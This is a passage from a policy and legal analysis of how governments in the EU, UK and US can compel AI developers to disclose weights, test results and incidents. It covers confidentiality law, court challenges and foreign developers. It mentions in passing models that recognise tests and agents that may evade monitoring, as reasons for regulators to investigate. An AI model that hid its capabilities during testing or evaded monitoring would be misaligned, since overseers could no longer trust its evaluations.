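The ranking is a judgement, and the middle rows could easily change places, but weights rank first by a wide margin. A government can do most of its testing without a copy of the weights, so it should almost never hold one.

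Information about unfixed security weaknesses also needs unusual care. In an appendix to their paper, Kolt and colleagues propose sending the results of penetration tests, in which hired attackers look for a way in, to other developers and independent experts as well as to the government. That seems like too many recipients until the developer has fixed the weaknesses the tests found.

Data sources rank low in how dangerous a leak would be, yet xAI has gone to court to avoid publishing a summary of its own sources. Companies object in proportion to what they stand to lose, so officials can't judge the danger of a leak by how strongly a company resists.

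### Who sees the information

After a developer answers an information notice, the government may share the information with another authority or an outside expert, or publish it. Only publication necessarily ends the secret. Ten officials can read a description of a training method without destroying its commercial value, provided they keep it confidential. Arguments against publishing the description therefore don't justify withholding it from those officials.

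A disclosure gateway is a legal provision that specifies to whom, and for what purpose, an authority may pass on information it has obtained. A gateway that is too narrow may prevent officials who learn of a danger from warning the people who could deal with it, while one that is too wide may let the information reach bodies with poor security or no real use for it. New York's gateway for summaries of internal use allows sharing with other governmental bodies in general, while California's law provides none.

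Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers send some information to only part of the government. For example, a cybersecurity agency might receive evidence about hacking and a biosecurity agency evidence about pathogens. They also point out that an incident report can describe a dangerous use of a model without revealing its architecture, training methods, computing power or data. If a report contains only what its recipients need, a leak will do less damage.

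### Confidentiality in the European Union

Under Article 78 of the AI Act, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, authorities can request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. They must also respect the confidentiality of trade secrets, including source code. Under the EU treaties, officials' duty of professional secrecy continues after they leave their jobs.

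Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The directive lets companies take legal action against people who unlawfully obtain, use or disclose such information. But it doesn't override laws that require companies to give trade secrets to public authorities, so a developer can't use it to avoid answering the Commission. The confidentiality duty in Article 78 of the AI Act has an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the directive, such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

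Members of the public can ask EU institutions for documents under a separate regulation from 2001. An institution must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

The AI Act restricts government access to source code more tightly for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, than for general-purpose models. National authorities can see a high-risk system's code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's July 2026 regulation requires only that access be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation.

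CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, asked in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) for model access to be a last resort, with queries through an API preferred to deeper access. Officials should start with queries if queries can answer their question. But a strict order of steps would let a company argue at each one that officials had already seen enough. It would also delay work that needs access to a model's internals from the start, such as finding out whether the model recognises tests.

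The Commission and national authorities can pass on information in several ways. Article 78 doesn't restrict their rights to exchange information and issue warnings. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for help under Article 75, as adopted in 2024. Within 30 days, the office must supply the information it considers relevant.

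The rules for sharing with other countries are more restrictive. The Commission and member states can share confidential information with foreign "regulatory authorities" if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. Britain's AI Security Institute isn't a regulator, so it might not qualify even if Britain signed such an agreement. If an EU evaluation then found a serious danger, British testers might receive only a general warning.

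### Confidentiality in the United Kingdom

Anyone can ask a British public authority for information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Three of the Act's exemptions matter most to developers:

- **Section 43** covers trade secrets and information whose release would harm someone's commercial interests. The authority must still release it unless the public interest in secrecy is stronger.
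- **Section 41** covers information that the authority received from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that person could sue over. Courts consider the public interest when deciding whether they could.
- **Section 44** covers information that another law forbids the authority to disclose. There is no public interest test.

Financial regulators can rely on section 44 because section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids their staff to disclose confidential information about a firm without consent. The ban also binds people who receive the information from the regulator. Under section 352, anyone who breaks it can go to prison for up to two years. Treasury regulations allow some disclosures, for example to prosecutors and other regulators. The ban doesn't cover a summary if nobody could work out from it which firm the information concerns.

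AISI has no such statute. It relies mostly on its agreements with developers, the ordinary law of confidence and the exemptions in sections 41 and 43. A developer therefore can't be certain that a document it gives AISI will stay secret, because disclosure may depend on how an official or tribunal weighs the public interest years later.

An AI law that copied section 348 would give developers more certainty and put officials at personal risk if they leaked information. But it would remove the public interest test, so an authority could refuse to release evidence of a serious danger even if the case for releasing it was overwhelming. A better version would allow publication where it is necessary to protect people from serious harm.

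### Confidentiality in the United States

Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. The official loses their job and can be imprisoned for up to a year. The Act wouldn't apply to a state employee who leaked a report that a developer had sent to California.

The American Freedom of Information Act lets the public request federal records, but its Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that they obtained from someone else. From 1974, courts often required evidence that releasing such commercial or financial information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court broadened the exemption in 2019 by dropping that requirement, in a case where the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how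 much each grocery shop received through the federal food aid programme.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), six of the nine justices rejected that requirement because it is not in the Act. They held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it with an assurance of privacy. They didn't decide whether information can qualify without such an assurance.

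A developer's unpublished test results should easily meet the first condition. The government can ensure that the second is met by promising confidentiality in writing whenever it asks for such information. But if a company publicizes a score, it can hardly claim that the score is confidential.

Justice Stephen Breyer and two colleagues disagreed in part. They would have allowed the government to withhold information only if releasing it would cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests, so embarrassment alone would not be enough. Breyer objected to an exemption that made public records "unavailable whenever government and business wish it so". The majority replied that Congress had wanted a balance, and that promising privacy can help the government get information vital to its work.

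The majority's point applies well to AI, because near misses are among the most useful things a developer can report and are often embarrassing. But Breyer's concern applies too. Under the majority's rule, an agency and a developer can agree to keep a poor safety result from the public without showing that its release would hurt anyone's business. A 2016 amendment to the Act, which came too late for the newspaper's request, may limit such agreements. It generally requires agencies to release information unless they foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, but lower courts have disagreed about what that means for Exemption 4.

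### When disclosure is a taking of property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. The US Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984) extended this protection to trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It sued over a law that let the agency publish much of this data and use it to assess rivals' applications. The court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

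| Date of submission | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No express promise of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After 30 September 1978 | Disclosure and use on terms set out in the law | No |

The Trade Secrets Act did not protect Monsanto's earliest data. The court explained that the Act punishes unauthorised disclosure but does not guarantee that Congress will never authorise disclosure. Even for data from the middle period, Monsanto's remedy was to seek compensation, so the lower court had been wrong to stop the agency from applying the law.

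Congress would therefore be wise to write the gateways for sharing information into any AI reporting law before developers send their first reports. If the law promised complete secrecy and Congress later allowed disclosure, developers could seek compensation for the reports they had already sent.

However, Monsanto is a less secure precedent for AI than it may seem, because the court relied partly on the company having submitted its data voluntarily in exchange for the benefits of registration. An AI reporting law without a licensing scheme offers developers no similar benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court refused to treat the ordinary right to sell a product as a special benefit of this kind. A developer reporting on a model it uses only internally isn't seeking to sell it in the first place.

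Trade secret protection matters most when a government can publish what it collects. In 2002 a federal appeals court held that a Massachusetts law was an unconstitutional taking because it required tobacco companies to give the state each brand's ingredient list, which the state could then publish. Requiring a confidential report is much safer legally, because the company can still keep the information from its competitors.

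xAI is now using the same argument against California's training data law, AB 2013. Since January 2026 the law has required developers of generative AI that is publicly available in the state to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak and is too vague, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* and LawAI. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported.

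On 5 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that he found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, which is not a finding that the law is constitutional. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* expected much more litigation, including an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The case concerns publication, so even if xAI won on its property claim, a state might still be able to collect the same summary in confidence.

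### Letting officials look without taking copies

Legal penalties deter officials from leaking on purpose, but they do little to stop hackers or prevent mistakes. The most reliable protection is for the government not to hold the information at all.

Officials can inspect the most sensitive material on the developer's own premises. The weights and source code never leave the building, so the government can't lose them. But the developer sees who comes, what they open and how long they spend on it, and can probably guess what the officials are worried about. Officials may also have to use the developer's computers and search tools, which makes their findings less independent. Inspecting a foreign developer this way means travelling abroad, with permission from either the other government or the company.

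Testing a model remotely avoids travel. The model stays on the developer's servers, where officials send it queries or run their own analysis software. They take away only the results. This can be as thorough as testing a copy if the developer allows deep access to the model's internals. But the government has to trust that the developer is running the right version, and the developer may record the officials' queries and learn from them.

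The Commission's power to have logs disabled is meant to address that last problem. CCIA Europe objected that developers need logs to detect intruders, and that the AI Act requires them to secure models with systemic risk. The trade group proposed confidentiality promises and controlled test environments instead. The final regulation kept the power, within limits.

A developer could log who connected, when, and how much data left its servers, but not what the evaluators asked. That would usually be enough to spot someone copying the weights. It wouldn't show whether an evaluator had used the model to plan an attack, so the government might keep its own sealed record of the questions in case of a later investigation.

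A reading room, where people can study material but not copy it, works well for documents. The Commission's regulation provides for one when the Commission has accused a developer and has another company's secrets in its case file. The accused company needs to see the evidence to defend itself. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read almost everything without redactions, if necessary at the Commission's premises, but can't tell their client what it contains. If one of them goes to work for the accused company or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation, the Commission must be told and given assurances that this person no longer has access to the documents.

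Reading rooms protect documents well, but they are slow to work in. An official can read a safety report there, but not a million pages of agent logs. The accused company's engineers, who could best judge the technical evidence, may see only the redacted version.

An authority can also restrict sensitive material to a few named staff. Fewer people can then leak it, but the restriction may also exclude someone who would have noticed that two developers had the same problem. Using outside experts involves a similar trade-off. CCIA Europe wanted to bar any one expert from evaluating several competing developers, because secrets might pass between them. The final regulation has no such ban, which is probably right, because comparing developers is one of the most useful things an evaluator can do.

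Setting dates for deleting data reduces what a hacker could steal. CCIA Europe complained that the draft regulation did not require experts to delete data when their contracts ended. The final text applies Article 78's deletion duty to these experts. But data that seems unimportant this year may explain an incident next year, and an institute that studies trends has no obvious point at which it stops needing old data. The institute could keep its results and a description of its methods, and delete the raw data after a fixed period unless an official gave a reason to keep it.

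Finally, the authority can publish a redacted summary. Readers learn something about the risks, but they can't check the conclusions against the evidence, and they have to trust whoever decided what to remove. Officials are better placed than the developer to decide this, since the developer has an interest in removing bad news along with trade secrets.

### Do governments leak?

Regulators have lost companies' secrets before. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems while it was assessing the Covid-19 vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech. The hackers took documents about the vaccine, some of which appeared online the following month. The agency said the hackers had altered some of the correspondence in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines.

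In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, and copied companies' earnings announcements before they were public. The announcements were in test filings, which companies had sent to check that their submissions would work. The SEC later alleged that traders had used 157 of these announcements to make at least $4.1 million.

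Secrecy laws would not have prevented either breach, because no official disclosed anything on purpose. The SEC case also shows the danger of holding information an agency doesn't need, since a test filing would have worked just as well with invented figures. The medicines agency, by contrast, needed detailed documents to judge the vaccine, and an AI regulator would likewise need some documents that hackers would want.

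Developers can therefore reasonably object to sending governments their most dangerous secrets. An office that held details of every developer's unfixed weaknesses would be a more attractive target than any one developer. The government could reduce this risk by reading the details at each developer's offices and recording only that a weakness exists and when the developer promised to fix it.

But developers aren't perfectly secure either. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about its technology from employees' discussions. It would be fairer to judge a government's copy by how much it adds to the risk that already exists at the company. A second copy of a model's weights would add a great deal of risk but help officials much less than a summary of test results, which would add little risk.

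### Do companies keep too much secret?

OpenAI told its staff about that breach in April 2023, but the public learned about it from the New York Times more than a year later. This raises the opposite objection, that confidentiality protects companies from criticism more than from competitors.

An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies in practice, because regulators face a strict necessity test while a company can often obstruct access just by claiming confidentiality. The necessity test does limit what authorities can request, but nothing in Article 78 lets a company withhold necessary information because it is a trade secret. The criticism is more convincing when applied to publication. Officials have little time to challenge hundreds of redactions, and they risk a lawsuit if they publish a real trade secret but seldom face consequences for withholding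 information that was wrongly claimed as one.

The history of American pesticide law supports the critics. The 1972 amendments protected trade secrets without defining them. The EPA thought the term mainly covered formulas and manufacturing processes, but pesticide companies won several lawsuits by arguing that the term could also cover health and safety data. As a result, the agency couldn't publish much of the evidence it had used to approve their products.

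Something similar seems to be happening in AI. xAI claims that a summary of its training data would reveal trade secrets, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs, according to LawAI. xAI may have found more valuable sources than its rivals, or the rivals may have published less than xAI thinks the law requires. Even so, a regulator that received such a claim would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

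In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify its confidentiality claim for each document or part of a document, supply a redacted version and describe what it removed. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission can treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has a week to object, and the Commission must then give reasons and wait at least another week before disclosing anything. CCIA Europe considered the first week too short for complicated files, which is fair when hundreds of documents arrive at once.

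These rules put the burden on the company, which knows why it wants something kept secret. But they cover only documents obtained for those proceedings, and don't expressly apply to the much larger amount of information the Commission may collect through ordinary requests and evaluations. A new law could require a short justification with every claim of confidentiality and let officials check a sample.

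Congress settled the pesticide dispute by separating safety data from manufacturing secrets. Since 1978 the EPA has been able to release health, safety and environmental data to most people who ask for it, but it needs the consent of the company that submitted the data before giving it to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies. The agency generally can't release data that would reveal manufacturing processes unless it decides that disclosure is necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk.

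An AI law could use a similar division, with the authority publishing test results and incidents but keeping training methods secret. The authority would also need to withhold detailed results from tests involving biological weapons, because they can be dangerous. It could still report that a model gave testers usable instructions, and whether the developer had fixed the problem, without publishing the instructions or the questions that produced them.

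## When can a company refuse, and what if it is based abroad?

Trade secrecy seldom excuses a company from answering a regulator, but the company may object that a demand exceeds the regulator's powers, lacks proper reasons or amounts to forcing a confession. American, European and British courts have ruled on such objections in cases about salt, hotels, cement and social media, and have mostly sided with the authorities. A developer based abroad may not need a legal ground for refusing if the regulator has no practical way to punish it for not answering.

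### Objections in American courts

In the leading American case, *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC demand for detailed reports from salt producers. The FTC had ordered them to stop fixing prices and wanted to check that they had obeyed. Under the ruling, an agency may seek information out of nothing more than "official curiosity" about whether companies are obeying the law. Its demand only has to fall within its authority, be reasonably definite and seek relevant information.

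The purpose stated in an agency's statute therefore matters more than any evidence the agency has of wrongdoing. If Congress made an institute responsible for studying the risks of advanced AI, the institute could ask about almost anything that bears on those risks. If the statute mentioned only compliance with a list of rules, a developer could object to any question that went beyond the list.

The government must normally give a company a chance to object before punishing it for refusing. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down this rule by five votes to four because owners couldn't first ask a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, to review the demand.

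The government can sometimes skip this step in closely regulated industries, but the court had recognised only four: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. AI development is unlikely to become the fifth while no federal law regulates it closely. An AI law could give a developer, for example, ten days to challenge a notice before penalties begin, and forbid it from deleting anything in the meantime. The court similarly suggested that police could guard a hotel's records until a hearing.

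Companies can't refuse to answer on the ground that their answers would incriminate them. The Fifth Amendment gives people that right, but the Supreme Court denied it to companies in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that a man who ran two small companies had to hand over their records even if doing so might incriminate him, though prosecutors could not tell a jury that he had handed them over. Employees can still refuse to answer interview questions if the answers might incriminate them, unless the government promises not to use the answers against them. A law that relies on records will therefore meet less resistance than one that relies on interviews.

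The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle, because it protects companies as well as people from being forced to speak. A California law required large social media companies to report to the state attorney general on how they defined and moderated hate speech, disinformation and other categories of content, and the state published the reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment, since they made companies express views on controversial subjects. California later agreed not to enforce them.

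Confidential reports are less open to challenge, but the First Amendment can apply to them too. A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had blocked a California law's requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The attorney general could demand these assessments but had to keep them confidential. The court still objected to making businesses form and write down opinions about content.

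A demand for test scores, computing records and incident logs looks much more like ordinary regulation. In March 2026, a judge was not persuaded by xAI's argument that requiring it to publish a summary of its training data was compelled speech, though he ruled only on whether to suspend the law. A developer would have a better argument against a duty to explain how its chatbot handles political misinformation. Congress could reduce the risk of a successful challenge by asking for facts wherever possible and putting any duty to publish in a separate section, so that a court could strike down that section and leave the rest of the law in place.

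### Objections in European courts

The main European cases come from competition law, but they are a useful guide because the European Commission has similar powers over AI developers. In the 1980s the Commission suspected Orkem, a French chemical company, of joining a plastics cartel. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a company must provide documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers help to prove that it broke the law. But the Commission can't make the company admit the breach. The court accepted questions about when meetings took place and who attended, but rejected some that would have made Orkem admit the purpose of its conduct.

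For AI, this means officials can ask which tests a developer ran and what the results were, but shouldn't ask why it failed to assess the risk properly. The factual questions are also more useful, because officials can check the answers against the logs.

In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision requiring the company to answer a very long questionnaire. The decision described the suspected breach so vaguely that the company couldn't tell whether the information was necessary for the investigation, even though the Commission issued it in 2011, more than two years after its first inspections of the cement industry. By the time of the ruling, the Commission had closed the case without finding a breach.

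The court was strict partly because the Commission already knew enough to be more specific. Officials at the start of an inquiry can be less precise, which helps when they are looking into a new kind of AI risk. They should still say what they are worried about, for example that a company's agents may have tried to evade monitoring, so that a court can assess the reason. A reason as general as "monitoring AI safety" could justify any question.

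Qualcomm, an American chipmaker, made similar arguments with less success. In 2017 the Commission ordered it to provide more information about its prices or face a penalty of €580,000 a day. Qualcomm said the request was unnecessary and too burdensome, particularly as the Commission had already set out its formal objections. The Court of Justice rejected these arguments in 2021. A demand can be proportionate even if it requires a lot of work. The Commission should therefore be able to send an AI developer detailed follow-up questions after an incident, as long as it gives proper reasons.

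### Objections in British courts

Ernest Saunders was chief executive of the brewer Guinness when it took over a rival in 1986. Government inspectors investigating the takeover had the power to make him answer their questions, and prosecutors later read his answers to the jury that convicted him. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that the prosecutors' use of his answers made his trial unfair, although the inspectors were allowed to question him.

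The ruling doesn't protect documents that already exist, so an engineer's email describing a dangerous fault could be used as evidence against the engineer. British statutes, including the *Online Safety Act 2023*, now generally limit how prosecutors can use compelled answers. An AI law should include the same limit, because the regulator would lose very little by it.

Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, is harder to work around. If a developer discovers a serious incident, it may ask its lawyers to lead the investigation, and the most candid account of what happened may then be privileged. In *SFO v ENRC* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a mining company could withhold its lawyers' interview notes and work by forensic accountants because it had expected a criminal prosecution.

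Legal privilege doesn't cover facts. A regulator can't demand a lawyer's interview notes, but it can demand the logs and ask the company what the model did. An AI law could require developers to write a factual record of every serious incident within days, separately from any legal advice. Privilege is narrower in EU competition law, which protects only advice from independent lawyers qualified in Europe. If courts applied that rule to the AI Act, an American developer couldn't withhold its in-house lawyers' advice.

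The most useful and most recent British case began in February 2026, when Ofcom sent information notices to Meta, TikTok and X about how they moderate content. The notices required data going back to January 2024, with deadlines running to March 2027, according to Rebel News' *Ofcom need not name a 'specific task' to demand platform data*. LBC's *Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom* reported that the companies told the High Court the data would cost "millions of pounds" to collect. On 30 October the court rejected their case in the first judicial test of Ofcom's power.

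The court held that Ofcom doesn't need a specific task in mind before it asks for information, because the purposes listed in the Act are broad. An AI institute with a similarly broad list of purposes wouldn't have to say in advance what it would do with the results, although the demand would still have to serve a purpose in the statute.

The companies also argued that Ofcom was evading the limits in the part of the Act on transparency reports. The court agreed that a public authority can't use a general power to get round safeguards on a more specific one. But according to Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026), it found that the two powers had different purposes, because transparency reports are for publication and Ofcom wanted this data for its own use. An AI law with both kinds of power could avoid this dispute by stating that neither limits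 the other.

TikTok also complained that Ofcom had wanted such a database since 2024 and had worked backwards to justify it. The judges accepted that Ofcom may have been inclined to send the notices but found that it had kept an open mind, partly because it had consulted the companies first. AI officials will often know what they want to ask long before they have the power to ask it, so they should also consult developers on draft notices.

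The companies' best argument was that the notices were disproportionate. The court decided this for itself, whereas it checked only whether Ofcom's view of what it needed was rational. The Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) explains that the companies had shown large compliance costs, but not how much the notices added to what they already spent on complying with the Act. The judges left open whether repeated requests might together become disproportionate. That could matter for AI, since an institute that follows trends would repeatedly ask the same few developers for figures.

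### What a government can use against a foreign company

A demand to a foreign company fails if the statute doesn't cover that company. In 2017 Britain's Serious Fraud Office was investigating the British subsidiary of KBR, an American engineering group. When an executive of the American parent came to London for a meeting, investigators handed her a notice demanding documents held abroad. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Parliament had not given the office this power over a foreign company with no business in Britain. An AI law should therefore expressly cover foreign developers and information stored abroad.

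Clear wording gives officials the right to ask. To get an answer, they need something the company wants to keep.

| Source of pressure | What officials can do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the market | Block sales until the company answers | The model isn't on sale there, or the company can do without the market |
| Local representative | Deliver notices and demand documents without involving a foreign court | The representative holds only paperwork |
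| Subsidiary and staff | Inspect offices, question employees and prosecute managers | The people who know the answers work elsewhere |
| Assets | Collect fines from local bank accounts or customers' payments | The company keeps nothing in the country |

Under Article 54 of the EU's AI Act, a foreign provider must appoint a local representative in writing before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative must keep the model's technical documentation for ten years, give it to the AI Office when asked and cooperate with officials. A representative that believes the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. Free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement on the same terms as from the documentation duty.

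A representative makes it harder for a company to claim it never received a notice, but can't hand over information the company hasn't shared with it. Officials may get more information from a subsidiary that does real work. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so Britain has more influence over these developers than over a company with no staff in the country. But a developer could move its researchers elsewhere if Britain used that influence too aggressively.

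### Ofcom's dispute with 4chan

4chan is an American internet forum that says it has no presence, infrastructure or operations abroad. But it told advertisers that more than 7% of its users were British, according to the court opinion quoted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026). The site has over 20 million visitors a month, so that would be roughly 1.4 million people. Ofcom concluded that the *Online Safety Act* applied to 4chan, and on 14 April 2025 sent it an information notice asking for its assessment of the risk from illegal content. Ofcom also asked for the company's worldwide revenue.

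4chan didn't provide the information. On 27 August, it and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. They claimed that Ofcom had violated their rights to free speech and against unreasonable searches and self-incrimination. They also argued that Ofcom had not delivered some documents in the way a treaty between the UK and the US requires (Taylor Wessing, 2025). In October 2025, Ofcom imposed the £20,000 fine for not answering, and in March 2026 it fined 4chan another £520,000, mostly for having no age checks.

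Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the lawsuit on 15 September 2026. He found that Ofcom is part of the British government under American law, so it is generally immune from lawsuits in the United States. He wrote that the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) points out that the judge didn't decide whether Ofcom's demands violate the First Amendment or whether it can collect its fines in the United States. If Ofcom tries to collect them, 4chan can raise its constitutional objections then, and American courts don't have to enforce foreign penalties.

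Both sides claimed to have won. The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator* reports Ofcom as saying that the court had acknowledged its right to investigate. 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, reads the opinion as a warning that Ofcom would do badly in an American court. He quotes Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, who told a parliamentary committee on 20 October that if foreign courts get in the way, "we won't be able to recover that money" (Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*). Her remark was conditional, so the word "defeat" in Byrne's title overstates it. But 4chan has not handed over its information, and there is no sign that it has paid.

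Dawes also told the committee that companies had paid only two of eleven fines under the Act, according to the political website Guido Fawkes, quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Four of the sites had blocked British users and three were still running unchanged. Ofcom had counted 16 fines by March, so the eleven may refer to companies or cases. Other companies have responded to the pressure. Ofcom fined a pornography provider £730,000 in September, including £30,000 for ignoring an information request, and the site has introduced age checks (Ofcom, 2026).

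When fines don't work, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from a site, or to make internet providers block it. Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* describes this as an option when a company fails in its safety duties. Blocking would protect British users of a forum, but it would do much less against a dangerous AI model. Criminals in another country could still use the model to attack British hospitals, and blocking it would give the British government no new information about it.

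Frontier developers sell to British businesses and have British staff, so most couldn't ignore a fine as easily as 4chan has. The 4chan dispute is a better guide to how a small developer with no foreign offices might behave. It could also affect every regulator that sends demands to American companies. Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would let Americans sue foreign authorities that Byrne calls censors, by removing those authorities' immunity. A developer might try to use such a law against a regulator that asked about a model's hacking ability, even though such questions have little to do with censorship.

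### When two governments disagree

Britain had no power to demand a model in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI. If it had, the companies would have had to choose between a British legal duty and an American request. Another government's request isn't normally a defence, so refusing Britain would have broken British law. But the companies have their headquarters, most of their staff and some of their most important customers in the United States, so they might well have accepted a British fine to avoid a dispute with the White House.

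The American government could also turn its request into a legal ban. In 2022 the Commerce Department stopped Nvidia from selling certain chips to China without a licence by sending the company a letter. A similar letter about model weights could make it illegal to send them to London. The letter might not stop British officials from querying a model that stays on American servers, because the department has generally not treated remote use of software as an export. The American government would probably need another legal basis to forbid that.

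Courts don't automatically excuse a company that faces contradictory laws. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), two French aircraft makers told the US Supreme Court that a French law forbade them to give evidence to Americans who were suing them over a plane crash. The court held that such a law doesn't stop an American judge from ordering a company to produce evidence, though judges should take the foreign government's interests into account. A British court could likewise order an American developer to produce evidence that US law forbade it to disclose, and the developer would then have to choose which country's law to break.

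A British statute could settle some of this in advance. It could state that an informal request from another government does not excuse a refusal to answer, and require a developer to tell British officials when it receives such a request. Where foreign law does forbid an answer, the statute could suspend penalties if the company shows that it applied for permission to give one. It could also delay the British release of a model until AISI had tested it.

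That last rule would not have affected Claude Mythos 5.1. ITPro reported that Anthropic gave nobody outside the United States access at release, so there was no British release to delay. To reach such a model, the duty would have to apply to any developer that does business in Britain and cover all its most capable models, including those it sells only abroad. That is legally possible, but the US government would probably object strongly, and to enforce it Britain would have to be willing to restrict the developer's other products. A British statute also could not cancel an American export ban or make an American court collect a fine.

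The United States has used access to its market to overcome a foreign ban. For years China stopped American inspectors from examining the Chinese firms that audit companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove those companies from American stock exchanges if the refusals continued for three years in a row. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and by December the inspectors reported full access. The threat worked because Chinese companies badly wanted American investors. Britain's market matters much less to an AI developer, although the EU's might be large enough for a similar threat to work.

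Agreements between governments can help them get information from companies abroad when threats don't work. In 2002 IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, created an arrangement under which its members use their own legal powers to get documents and testimony for one another. More than 120 authorities have joined. A British regulator investigating fraud can therefore ask its American counterpart to question a company in New York, whether or not its own legal powers extend there.

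A similar agreement for AI would have a weakness at present, because CAISI has no power to demand anything from American developers, for itself or for Britain. The United States could still promise to share its own test results, or to finish its review within a fixed time and then let allied institutes test the model. In April 2024, Britain and the United States signed a non-binding memorandum on testing AI models together, but it evidently gave AISI no right to Mythos 5.1. A binding treaty would be stronger, though a partner could still withdraw or claim an exception for national security.

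### Models that anyone can download

A government can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission. AISI can download one made in China, run it on British computers, train it further and examine its internals for as long as it likes, without the developer learning what it asked the model. This gives AISI deeper access than most voluntary agreements do, and no foreign government can withdraw that access after the model is released.

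The weights don't show what data the developer used, which dangerous abilities it found in its own tests, how its staff used the model before release or whether a more capable version exists. Some developers publish part of this information. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, releases the training data and code for its OLMo models, but the companies behind the most capable open models generally don't.

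Officials would therefore still want to send these developers information notices, but would have less to threaten them with. A developer that gives its model away may have no customers or office in the country, and a ban would achieve little. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval, which might give a Chinese developer a reason to refuse.

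A statute could let a government send notices to local companies that host or adapt open models, just as Ofcom can question anyone who appears to have the information it needs. These companies could explain who uses a model and what has gone wrong with it, but they would know little about how the original developer trained it. To learn that, a government would have to rely on the developer's goodwill, its home government's cooperation, or former employees willing to talk.

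## Should the institute hold the powers, or a separate regulator?

A government must first decide which public body will send legal demands to developers. The choice is particularly open in Britain, which has no AI regulator and whose respected safety institute has no legal powers. In autumn 2026, two parliamentary committees called for a new regulator, but the government has not committed to creating one.

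### The British proposals

In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the Labour government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, according to PPC Land's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). More than two years later, it had not introduced a bill.

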